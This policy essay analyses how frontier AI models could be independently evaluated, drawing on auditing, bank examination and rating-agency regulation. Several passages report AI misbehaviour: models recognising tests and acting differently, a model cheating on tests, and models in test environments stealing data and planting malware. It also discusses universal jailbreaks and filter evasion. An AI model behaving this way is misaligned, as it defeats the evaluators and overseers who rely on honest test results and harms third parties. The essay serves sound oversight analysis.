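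Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics rather than only check the ones a company prefers. This makes sense, because Heron's developer knows which tests the model will pass and could choose those. A reasonable compromise would be a small set of compulsory tests, so that results are comparable, plus any others the evaluator thinks necessary. The exact questions would have to stay secret, like the NSA's. Larch, by contrast, can read every accounting rule before preparing its accounts, and the accounts are better for it.

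### Models that notice the test

Some models can detect when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

There is evidence that some models behave differently when they recognize a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model said it suspected a test in about 13 percent of the transcripts from one set of automated checks. Researchers then suppressed patterns inside the model that seemed to represent this suspicion, and in some tests it misbehaved more often. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, models were less likely to secretly take forbidden actions when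 their reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test.

By early 2026, test awareness was making some evaluations hard to use. Apollo found no egregious misbehavior in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. This was much like an auditor's disclaimer of opinion, but a disclaimer would have stopped Larch's share sale, while Anthropic could still release its model.

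Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognized a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road. AI evaluators can similarly examine records of real use or build tests from them. But unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to cheat, a model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Heron's developer could therefore honestly promise that it had not rigged the results and still be wrong about how the model behaves outside tests.

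Test awareness affects some measurements more than others. If Heron's filters are separate programs that scan for dangerous biology, they will probably treat a test request like any other. The problem is worst for questions about the model's own conduct, such as whether it would deceive its developer or get around monitoring, so favorable results on those questions deserve less confidence.

### What a clean run proves

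Suppose an evaluator sends Heron 300 dangerous requests and the filters block them all. If the filters let through a fraction *p* of such requests, the chance of 300 blocks in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. The evaluator can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. For *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

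A filter that missed one request in 200 would still have a 22 percent chance of passing this test without a miss. If users sent a million similar requests, it would let through about 5,000. The evaluator would need about 3 million trials without failure to show with the same confidence that the filter missed fewer than one in a million.

The formula works only if the trials are independent. An AI model could write 3 million test requests fairly cheaply, but if they are rewordings of 50 basic questions, the evaluator may have learned little more than 50 trials would show, and the upper limit would be closer to 6 percent. Rerunning the same requests after fixing a failure has a similar flaw, because the developer may have fixed only the model's responses to those requests.

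Deliberate misuse is a more serious problem because the formula also assumes that the test requests are a fair sample of the ones the model will receive, but an attacker looks for requests that work. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. After that, the attacker can repeat the successful method, and the 1 percent figure no longer applies. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocked more than 99 percent of attempts that used one reported technique, but evaluators can't use that figure to predict how the filter would do against a technique nobody had reported.

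For misuse, it is more informative to measure how much effort skilled people need to defeat the safeguards. The UK institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks, methods that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. The effort required varied greatly. For two models released six months apart, its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second.

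Underwriters Laboratories already rates safes this way. A safe with its TL-30 rating has to withstand 30 minutes of attack by experts with tools. An AI evaluator could report that five specialists had failed to defeat Heron's filters in 200 hours of work. That would be clear and useful, but it might go out of date quickly, since a newer AI model could help the next attacker work much faster. It would also leave out some defenses. If the developer closes accounts that make repeated dangerous requests, a real attacker may not get 200 hours.

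### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act would have IVOs judge whether a developer's precautions are "adequate to ensure" that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would have to consider the size and probability of each. Suppose Heron has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If its expected benefits are worth $5 billion, it passes.

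If the probability is 1 in 100, the expected cost is $10 billion and Heron fails. Heron passes if the probability is below 1 in 200. No existing test could reliably show an evaluator whether the probability is above or below that threshold, because the answer depends so heavily on estimates about attackers.

The benefits are nearly as easy to dispute. Heron's customers might get $5 billion of value from it, but if a rival's model could do 90 percent of the same work, releasing Heron would add only $500 million. Heron would then fail even at a probability of 1 in 1,000. The bill doesn't specify which figure to use, or whether to count one year of benefits or the model's whole life.

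It also provides no way to compare money with deaths. US agencies commonly value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths has an expected cost of $13 billion. Many people would object to this calculation because most of the dead would have gained nothing from Heron. Under this test, a more profitable or useful model could also legally be more dangerous.

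Even the bill's definition of catastrophic risk is open to argument. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so Heron's developer couldn't use this exclusion just because a rival's model gave the same answers. But another part of the definition covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available," and the developer might argue that the rival had already made it available.

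A good reason to consider benefits is that a rule allowing no catastrophic risk at all might block every frontier model, including ones that could speed up medical research. The FDA weighs benefits against risks for every new drug, but drug trials measure both, and mostly the same patients experience both. An evaluator of Heron would have much weaker evidence, and the people who benefit would largely be different from the people at risk.

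Congress could set a fixed limit on risk instead. In 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a safety goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death. A similar limit for AI would avoid the argument over benefits, and developers would know in advance what they had to achieve. But evaluators would still have to estimate the probability of a disaster, and they have nothing like the data that nuclear engineers have on pump and valve failures.

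### Narrower opinions

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by making narrower claims. Accountants already do this in agreed-upon procedures engagements, where they carry out specified checks and report what they found without giving an overall opinion. An AI evaluator could do the same with a developer's tests, much as Heron's compliance auditor did, and check whether the developer reported the results accurately.

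Such claims are valuable because someone else can check them, as the engineers in Gujarat checked pollution readings. An auditor giving a narrow opinion would also catch a developer that skipped a test or left out a bad result. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit is mostly of this kind, though the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls.

Suppose Heron's evaluator reports that it sent 1,200 requests from the developer's test suite to the release version, with the filters on, and that the filters blocked every one. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate for requests like those is probably below 0.25 percent. The report could be accurate and still miss the hole in Heron's filters, because none of the requests was split into innocent-looking pieces. It also wouldn't cover whether the tests were hard enough, what the company had chosen not to test, or whether the remaining risk was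 acceptable.

Requiring the evaluator to list the important things it didn't test would help. The FRONTIER Act already requires each IVO report to describe its scope, methods and limitations. Brundage and colleagues would go further by requiring auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and having the finding lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A finding about Heron's filters could lapse when the developer changed the filters or someone published a new way around them.

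An evaluator could also give a somewhat broader opinion on whether the evidence supports the developer's own risk estimate, as auditors do with management's estimate of a lawsuit's cost. The evaluator wouldn't have to decide how much risk the public should accept in exchange for a more useful model. If Congress wants evaluators rather than a public official to decide this, it should at least tell them which benefits to count and how much risk is too much.

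## Access, staffing and timing

Even a narrow opinion can cover only what the evaluator has examined. An evaluator that has seen only the public version of Heron can report how often the filters failed, but not whether the developer left out a bad test result. Examining more takes more people and time, and the developer may change the model before the evaluator finishes.

### What each kind of access adds

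An evaluator with access only to the public product can send Heron dangerous requests and count how many get past the filters. To measure how dangerous Heron would be if the filters failed or a thief stole its weights, the evaluator needs a version without safeguards. Access to the raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers, also helps because the notes may contain a suspicion that the request is a test.

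Internal records let an evaluator compare the company's public account with the evidence behind it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the risk report and a lot of other unpublished data. An outsider with only the public version would have found it hard to challenge the company on this point.

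Training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) can help explain why a model behaves well. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on behavioral tests. If Heron's developer had trained it on very similar tests, its high scores would be much weaker evidence that it behaves well.

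Staff know things that nobody wrote down. An engineer might mention that the team stopped logging some of Heron's activity because the files were too large, and an evaluator who didn't know about the gap wouldn't have asked for the missing logs. An evaluator who watches the company's operations for months can also see whether the company follows its written rules, such as requiring a safety team to approve each launch, when a launch is late and the safety team says no.

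### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels depend mainly on how much the auditor accepts without checking, so they correspond only roughly to kinds of access.

| Level | What the evaluator would roughly need | What it could support for Heron | What it couldn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
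| AAL-1 | The model, some unpublished information and the company's explanations | A finding about one version over a limited period | A claim that the company left nothing important out |
| AAL-2 | More records, staff interviews and evidence of how the company makes decisions | An opinion on the company's safety practices as well as the model | A claim that nobody deliberately misled the evaluator |
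| AAL-3 | Access to all the relevant systems and processes, with few facts taken on trust | A much firmer opinion on the whole company | A guarantee against the most careful deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous evidence that the company can't fake | A finding that the company is hiding nothing important | A decision that the remaining risk is acceptable |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, it treated AAL-1 as the best of current practice and the top two levels as not yet feasible.

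Financial auditors can look for deception partly by asking outsiders. An auditor checks Larch's cash by writing directly to its bank. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion it had reported as cash in Asian bank accounts turned out not to exist. For several years its auditor, EY, had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank directly.

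Financial auditors can ask a company's bank to confirm its balances, but AI evaluators have no equivalent source. To rule out a secret version of Heron, an evaluator might have to account for all the developer's computing power, perhaps with records from chip suppliers and data centers. It would also have to confirm that the model it tested was the one the company was running. A law that required a sign-off should therefore state the level of assurance it expects, or the public may think an AAL-1 report provides much more assurance than it does.

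### METR at Anthropic

Until recently, an outside review could mean reading a single document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, but it cut nothing.

Embedded evaluators are outside staff who work inside a developer with continuing, employee-like access. Under terms Anthropic announced in October 2026, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data,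 legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR published its first large study from inside Anthropic on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks, required the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models for data analysis. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

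The public can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. For this study it could redact anything not already public, a much broader scope than the categories it announced in October. The work began in August, so older terms may have applied. METR's next reports should show how much the new terms help.

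Investors don't see an auditor's working papers either, but auditors follow detailed standards, and PCAOB inspectors can read the papers. Cotra argues that evidence about AI risk should be public because researchers haven't yet agreed on how to measure the risk, so they need to see and criticize one another's reasoning. That is a good argument for redacting less, at least where the evidence wouldn't help an attacker.

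### Four evaluators at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get employee-like access to OpenAI too. The arrangements OpenAI described on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, subject to redaction |
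| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a study of monitoring is planned | Its findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

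Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

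NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also gives the company some control over what its employees can reveal. An employee who wanted to report a manager's mistake might well give up once OpenAI had to be involved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the field had no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to people who weren't on the list.

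Transluce has six weeks for its pilot with OpenAI, starting in early December, and is taking no payment. It can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that this access is not "employee-like". OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

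The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most troubling of these terms. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its developers, the board committee would learn of it but the public wouldn't. Mowshowitz is right to welcome the program and consider its evaluators well chosen, and he is also right that it falls short of Altman's promise.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often give software companies this time, which makes sense for flaws that attackers could exploit. Under a release gate, though, the developer should have to use that time before release. Otherwise it could launch Heron while the evaluator was still withholding its findings about the filters.

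### How bank examiners differ

Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners whom US regulators place inside the largest banks. Both work on site and see confidential records. But the law lets a national bank examiner inspect all the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The examiner's agency can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice, fine it or remove its executives. A bank can't dismiss examiners for reaching conclusions it dislikes, but SE Gyges correctly objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

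Federal law also lets a bank show examiners privileged material without losing the right to withhold it from others. Anthropic has no such assurance when it shares records with METR, so its lawyers have a good reason to withhold some important ones.

In 2012, the main regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners working full time at JPMorgan Chase, more than ten times the size of METR's team at Anthropic. The examiners still failed to prevent trades by the bank's London office that lost more than $6 billion that year, partly because the bank had left important information out of its reports to them.

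Examiners with legal power don't always use it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen serious problems but had not acted forcefully enough.

METR has the advantage over bank examiners that it can tell the public when it disagrees with Anthropic. Examiners generally keep their findings secret to avoid starting a run on the bank. The threat of publication gives METR some influence, especially over a company preparing to sell shares, but METR can't make Anthropic delay a model. An evaluator with an examiner's right of access and METR's right to publish would be stronger than either METR or a bank examiner.

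### When a finding goes out of date

Larch's accounts cover a year that ended in December. Before signing in March, its auditor must check for important events since then, such as the bankruptcy of a major customer. Nothing Larch does after the auditor signs can change how many scooters it sold in the year the accounts cover.

Heron's developer, by contrast, keeps working on the model before and after the evaluator signs. A sensible rule might treat the main changes like this:

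| Time | What happens | Does the evaluator need to give a fresh opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks before release | Staff begin using an early version to write and run code | Yes, on the controls over internal use |
| 6 weeks before release | Further training makes Heron much better at biology | Yes, on its capabilities |
| Release day | The public gets the version the evaluator tested | No, if the developer can prove it is the same version |
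| 2 weeks after | The developer changes Heron's tone | Usually not, but automated tests should run again |
| 5 weeks after | The developer loosens the filters because they block students' homework | Yes, on the filters |
| 9 weeks after | Heron gains access to software that designs DNA | Yes, on biological risk |
| 14 weeks after | A stranger publishes a new way around the filters | Yes, on the filters, although the developer changed nothing |
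| 30 weeks after | Major retraining produces Heron 2 | Yes, on everything |

Most of these events require a new opinion on only one part of the system. Brundage and colleagues propose combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after major events and automated checks of things that change daily. This would be much cheaper than repeating the whole evaluation every few weeks.

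The maker of a medical device that uses AI can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates, including the tests each one must pass. Once the plan is approved, the company can make those updates without a new application, as long as it stays within the plan. Heron's developer could get similar permission for routine filter updates, while any new connection to laboratory equipment would need a separate review.

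Small updates could still add up. If each of ten updates made Heron 5 percent more likely to complete a dangerous task, the total increase would be 63 percent, because 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63. Accountants must consider small errors both individually and together, and evaluators should do the same with updates. The developer would have to report even minor updates, since it can't be the only judge of what is minor.

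### Internal use and open weights

A release gate would not affect the first event in the table, when staff start using Heron internally. By then Heron may be able to run code on the company's computers, perhaps with fewer safeguards than the customer version will have. It could damage those systems, leak the company's secrets or interfere with the training of its successor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version comes too late to catch such problems.

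METR has tried assessing companies on a schedule that doesn't depend on releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and information about how they monitored those models at work. Each company got a private report and approved what METR could disclose from it. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying whether a developer's own AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.

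A law could require a similar assessment before staff gave a new model broad access to company systems. Requiring one before anyone used the model at all would be impractical, because the evaluator has to use it too. The rule could instead apply when the model can do something dangerous, such as change the company's security software or run for days without supervision.

Once people have copied Heron's weights to their own computers, the developer can't update the model, see how they use it or close their accounts. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. Users can also remove its safeguards. Also in 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a later Llama model for less than $200.

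An evaluator of an open-weight model should largely ignore filters that users can switch off. It also has to consider what people might build around the model later, because they can keep using downloaded copies even if the evaluator withdraws its favorable opinion. For that reason, sign-off should probably require a larger safety margin than for a hosted model.

### Too few evaluators and too little time

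Nobody keeps an official count of organizations qualified to evaluate frontier models, partly because no one has settled what qualifies them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there are few. Anthropic's October announcement lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and OpenAI's lists Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. That makes six organizations, since both companies use METR. Government testers and private security firms such as Irregular add to the total, but they don't all cover the same risks.

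Freedman and Hadfield think the expertise already exists outside the developers, and that a system is needed to require and reward its use. They may be right about cybersecurity, which has a large industry, but they are less convincing about deception by AI models, a subject only a few small teams have studied closely. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

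METR's study at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the staff a release gate would need. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to study one question at one company. A full review of Heron that involved five questions of that size would take about 140 person-weeks, or seven weeks for a team of 20. If five developers each released four such models a year, evaluators would need roughly 60 full-time specialists, assuming they could spread the work evenly. Funding for that many is well within reach, since METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Finding 60 people with the right skills who don't already work for the developers would be harder.

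Auditing has many more firms, but a few dominate the market for large clients. Well over a thousand firms are registered with the PCAOB, yet the US Government Accountability Office found in 2008 that the Big Four audited 98 percent of public companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. A large company may have even fewer choices, because one of the four may already do consulting work for it that rules the firm out as auditor. AI evaluation could become similarly concentrated, since an organization that has already worked inside a developer will find the next review easier than a newcomer would.

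Evaluators have often had far less than seven weeks. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to test its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR also had less time with o3 than with an earlier model and that METR warned its results might be less complete. METR still noticed that o3 tended to cheat on tests.

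A delay probably costs a developer much more than the evaluation itself. If Heron would earn $3 billion in its first year, a month's delay postpones about $250 million of revenue. If Heron would stay ahead of its rivals for only six months, the delay also takes up a sixth of that lead. The developer might recover some of the lost sales later, but others would go to a competitor. The delay also hurts customers, especially those who would have used Heron to find and fix security holes before attackers found them.

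Starting reviews earlier would avoid most of this delay. A team with continuous access, like that of IVOs under the FRONTIER Act, could leave only the final checks for the end. Because there are so few evaluators, a sign-off requirement would also need a fair rule for the order of reviews. Otherwise, the last company in the queue could fall months behind a rival whose model was no safer.

Developers can tolerate some delay. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety. But a developer will find a compulsory wait harder to accept if its competitors abroad don't face one.

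### When the test itself does harm

Unlike counting Larch's scooters for an audit, testing a frontier model can endanger bystanders, because the evaluator may have to ask the model to do something dangerous, often with its safeguards off. Safety tests can be dangerous in other industries too, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster happened during one.

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 all began as tests. Freedman and Hadfield explain that Anthropic's three break-ins happened after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data from one company and planted malware at another. Meta disclosed an incident soon afterward.

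By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company's September review, found that testers had told the models they were in a simulation. The models then discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The testers should have made sure this was a simulation before telling the models so, and a human contractor given the same instruction might have made an error similar to the models'.

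Evaluators are also attractive targets for thieves, because they may hold secrets from several competing developers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole an access key for public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

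Safety rules for testing should require someone other than the team running a test to confirm that the test network is isolated. Staff should watch dangerous tests live and be able to stop them. If a model escapes anyway, the evaluator should have to tell the affected company at once. Doing some of the testing at the developer's site would mean fewer copies of the unprotected model, though the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents show that developers' sites aren't reliably safe either.

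Isolation also makes tests less realistic. A model that can't reach the internet may never show what it would do there, and it may be more likely to recognize that it is being tested. Evaluators can build convincing imitations of outside networks, as the UK institute did, but that can take months. For the most dangerous abilities, isolation is probably still the right choice, even if it makes the test somewhat less informative.

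Outsiders would still bear some of the risk. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for evaluators who test in good faith, but only if they follow established good practice and the protection doesn't leave a gap in liability. The second condition matters most to a company like Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in a test.

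## What happens to an evaluator that gets it wrong

An evaluator can also do harm by passing a model that it should have failed. If that happened with Heron, the government could revoke the evaluator's license, victims could try to sue it, or an inspector might already have noticed its poor work. Auditors and rating agencies have faced all three, and their experience suggests that regular inspection would do the most to keep AI evaluators careful. Lawsuits and license revocation usually come only after a disaster, which may be too rare to worry an evaluator and too large for it to pay for.

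### How the PCAOB inspects audits

PCAOB inspectors review the evidence behind some of an audit firm's finished audits. They choose most of these audits because the risk of a mistake seems high, and pick a few at random. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

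The most serious findings go into Part I.A of a public report. They mean that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence, even if the accounts turned out to be right. If Larch's auditor never looked for missing sales, inspectors could fault the audit even if Larch had recorded every scooter it sold. Similarly, without waiting for someone to make a pathogen, an AI inspector could discover that Heron's evaluator had never tried splitting up a dangerous request.

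The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problems. On September 1, it published such criticisms from two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026).

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with Part I.A findings at the six largest firms.

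| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

Because inspectors look for risky audits, these figures probably overstate how often audits are deficient. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) also cautions that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm, though the center represents the audit industry. Results in some other parts of the industry are much worse. Inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

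Audit firms have also tried to cheat on inspections. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, so its partners could improve the paperwork first. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. A body that inspects AI evaluators would also need to keep its plans from leaking to them.

### Better audits or gentler inspectors

The combined deficiency rate of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) fell from 20 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2025. EY credits its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) casts doubt on the drop. It estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that such a large drop would happen by chance, and a 2025 rate of 14 to 17 percent if the earlier trend had continued.

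That rules out luck as the explanation, but not better auditing. The post suggests that the board may have removed some findings at the firms' request, though it describes this as speculation. As further evidence, it notes that a firm sees a draft of its report and has 30 days to object, after which the board can change the findings. The firm can then ask the SEC to review them before publication. All four reports had the same date in 2025, but in 2026 their dates ranged from May 21 to July 22. Unlike the year before, the board also published no study explaining the improvement.

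Inspectors still faulted a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, so they hadn't stopped looking for problems. They could still have been lenient with the largest firms. Outsiders can't check, because the law keeps the drafts and objections confidential. An AI inspector could avoid this suspicion by publishing how many draft findings it dropped and why.

The PCAOB has also become politically weaker. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. Canadian Accountant reports that the board's budget was cut by 9 percent and its staff by about 5 percent. The board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

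Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the PCAOB has proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would make the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. The board still plans to spend $350 million in 2027 and to overhaul inspections so that they find problems faster, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026). The SEC must approve the budget.

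The board's legal position isn't secure either. An accountant facing discipline has challenged its funding, its appointments and its internal hearings as unconstitutional. In June 2026 a federal appeals court refused to let him sue under a pseudonym, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026), but the court didn't decide his constitutional claims.

An AI inspector would face similar pressure, probably from richer companies. The FRONTIER Act doesn't create a program of regular inspections, though it would make one possible. IVOs would have to keep their supporting materials for at least five years and show them to officials on request. The Commerce Department could also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. It would be better to require random checks of this kind every year, because otherwise the department could choose never to order one.

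### How the SEC examines rating agencies

The Dodd-Frank Act requires the SEC to examine every registered rating agency at least once a year and publish a summary of what it finds. Examiners check for conflicts of interest, weak internal controls and departures from the rating agency's own procedures. But Congress barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

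An SEC examiner can object if an analyst ignored a credit rating agency's method for rating mortgage bonds, but can't make the agency adopt a better one. PCAOB inspectors have more power, since they can decide that an auditor's evidence was inadequate. In Heron's case, an SEC-style examiner would check whether the evaluator ran all the tests in its plan, while a PCAOB-style inspector could object that those tests were too easy.

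The restriction rightly stops officials from changing ratings they dislike, such as S&P's 2011 downgrade of the US government's own credit. But it can leave regulators with little to enforce except record-keeping rules. In 2024 the SEC fined six agencies more than $49 million in total for failing to preserve employees' electronic messages, which revealed little about the quality of their ratings.

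### Losing a license

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require the Commerce Department to revoke an IVO's license on any of several grounds, including a misleading application, lost independence and obsolete methods. The department would also have to revoke the license if a model the IVO had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, even if nobody had been hurt.

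To keep its license after such a failure, an IVO would have to prove that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate corrections. It would also have to prove that the failure happened because the developer ignored those recommendations, not because of any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

Suppose Heron's IVO reports in January that the filters miss split-up requests and recommends a specific repair. The IVO keeps its license whether or not the developer makes the repair. But if the IVO never notices the flaw, it loses its license, even if no other evaluator would have found it. The bill makes no exception for an IVO that took reasonable care.

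This rule would encourage candor about problems the IVO knows about, but also defensive warnings, because a missed problem could end the IVO's business while an unnecessary warning would do it much less harm. A vague warning wouldn't protect the IVO, since its recommendations have to be adequate, but a long list of specific ones might. An IVO might list 80 weaknesses when five really matter and recommend an expensive repair for each. The developer and the Commerce Department would then have trouble telling which warnings were urgent.

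Rating agencies seem to have become more defensive when Dodd-Frank increased their legal and regulatory risks. In a 2015 paper, Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found that agencies gave companies lower ratings after the law passed and issued more false warnings, meaning speculative ratings for companies that didn't default within a year. Downgrades also became less informative to investors. Some caution was probably overdue after 2008, but the ratings didn't become more accurate overall.

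Defensive warnings would do limited damage under the FRONTIER Act because the developer could still release Heron. If release required the evaluator's approval, the same incentive could keep many safe models off the market.

The rule also handles honest corrections badly. Suppose the IVO misses the hole in January, discovers it in April and promptly files a supplemental report. The bill counts problems identified in supplemental reports, but the late discovery suggests the January assessment was deficient, which could defeat the exception. An IVO that feared this might be slow to conclude it had made a mistake. Aviation handles this better. A US pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, as long as the violation didn't involve an accident or a crime. Congress could protect an IVO that corrected its honest mistake before anyone was harmed.

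Revocation may also be too severe for officials to use. After Enron's collapse destroyed Arthur Andersen, only four large audit firms remained. In 2005 KPMG admitted wrongdoing over illegal tax shelters, and prosecutors let it pay $456 million instead of putting it on trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared reducing the four firms to three. There are even fewer experienced AI evaluators, so revoking one license could leave a developer with nobody to hire.

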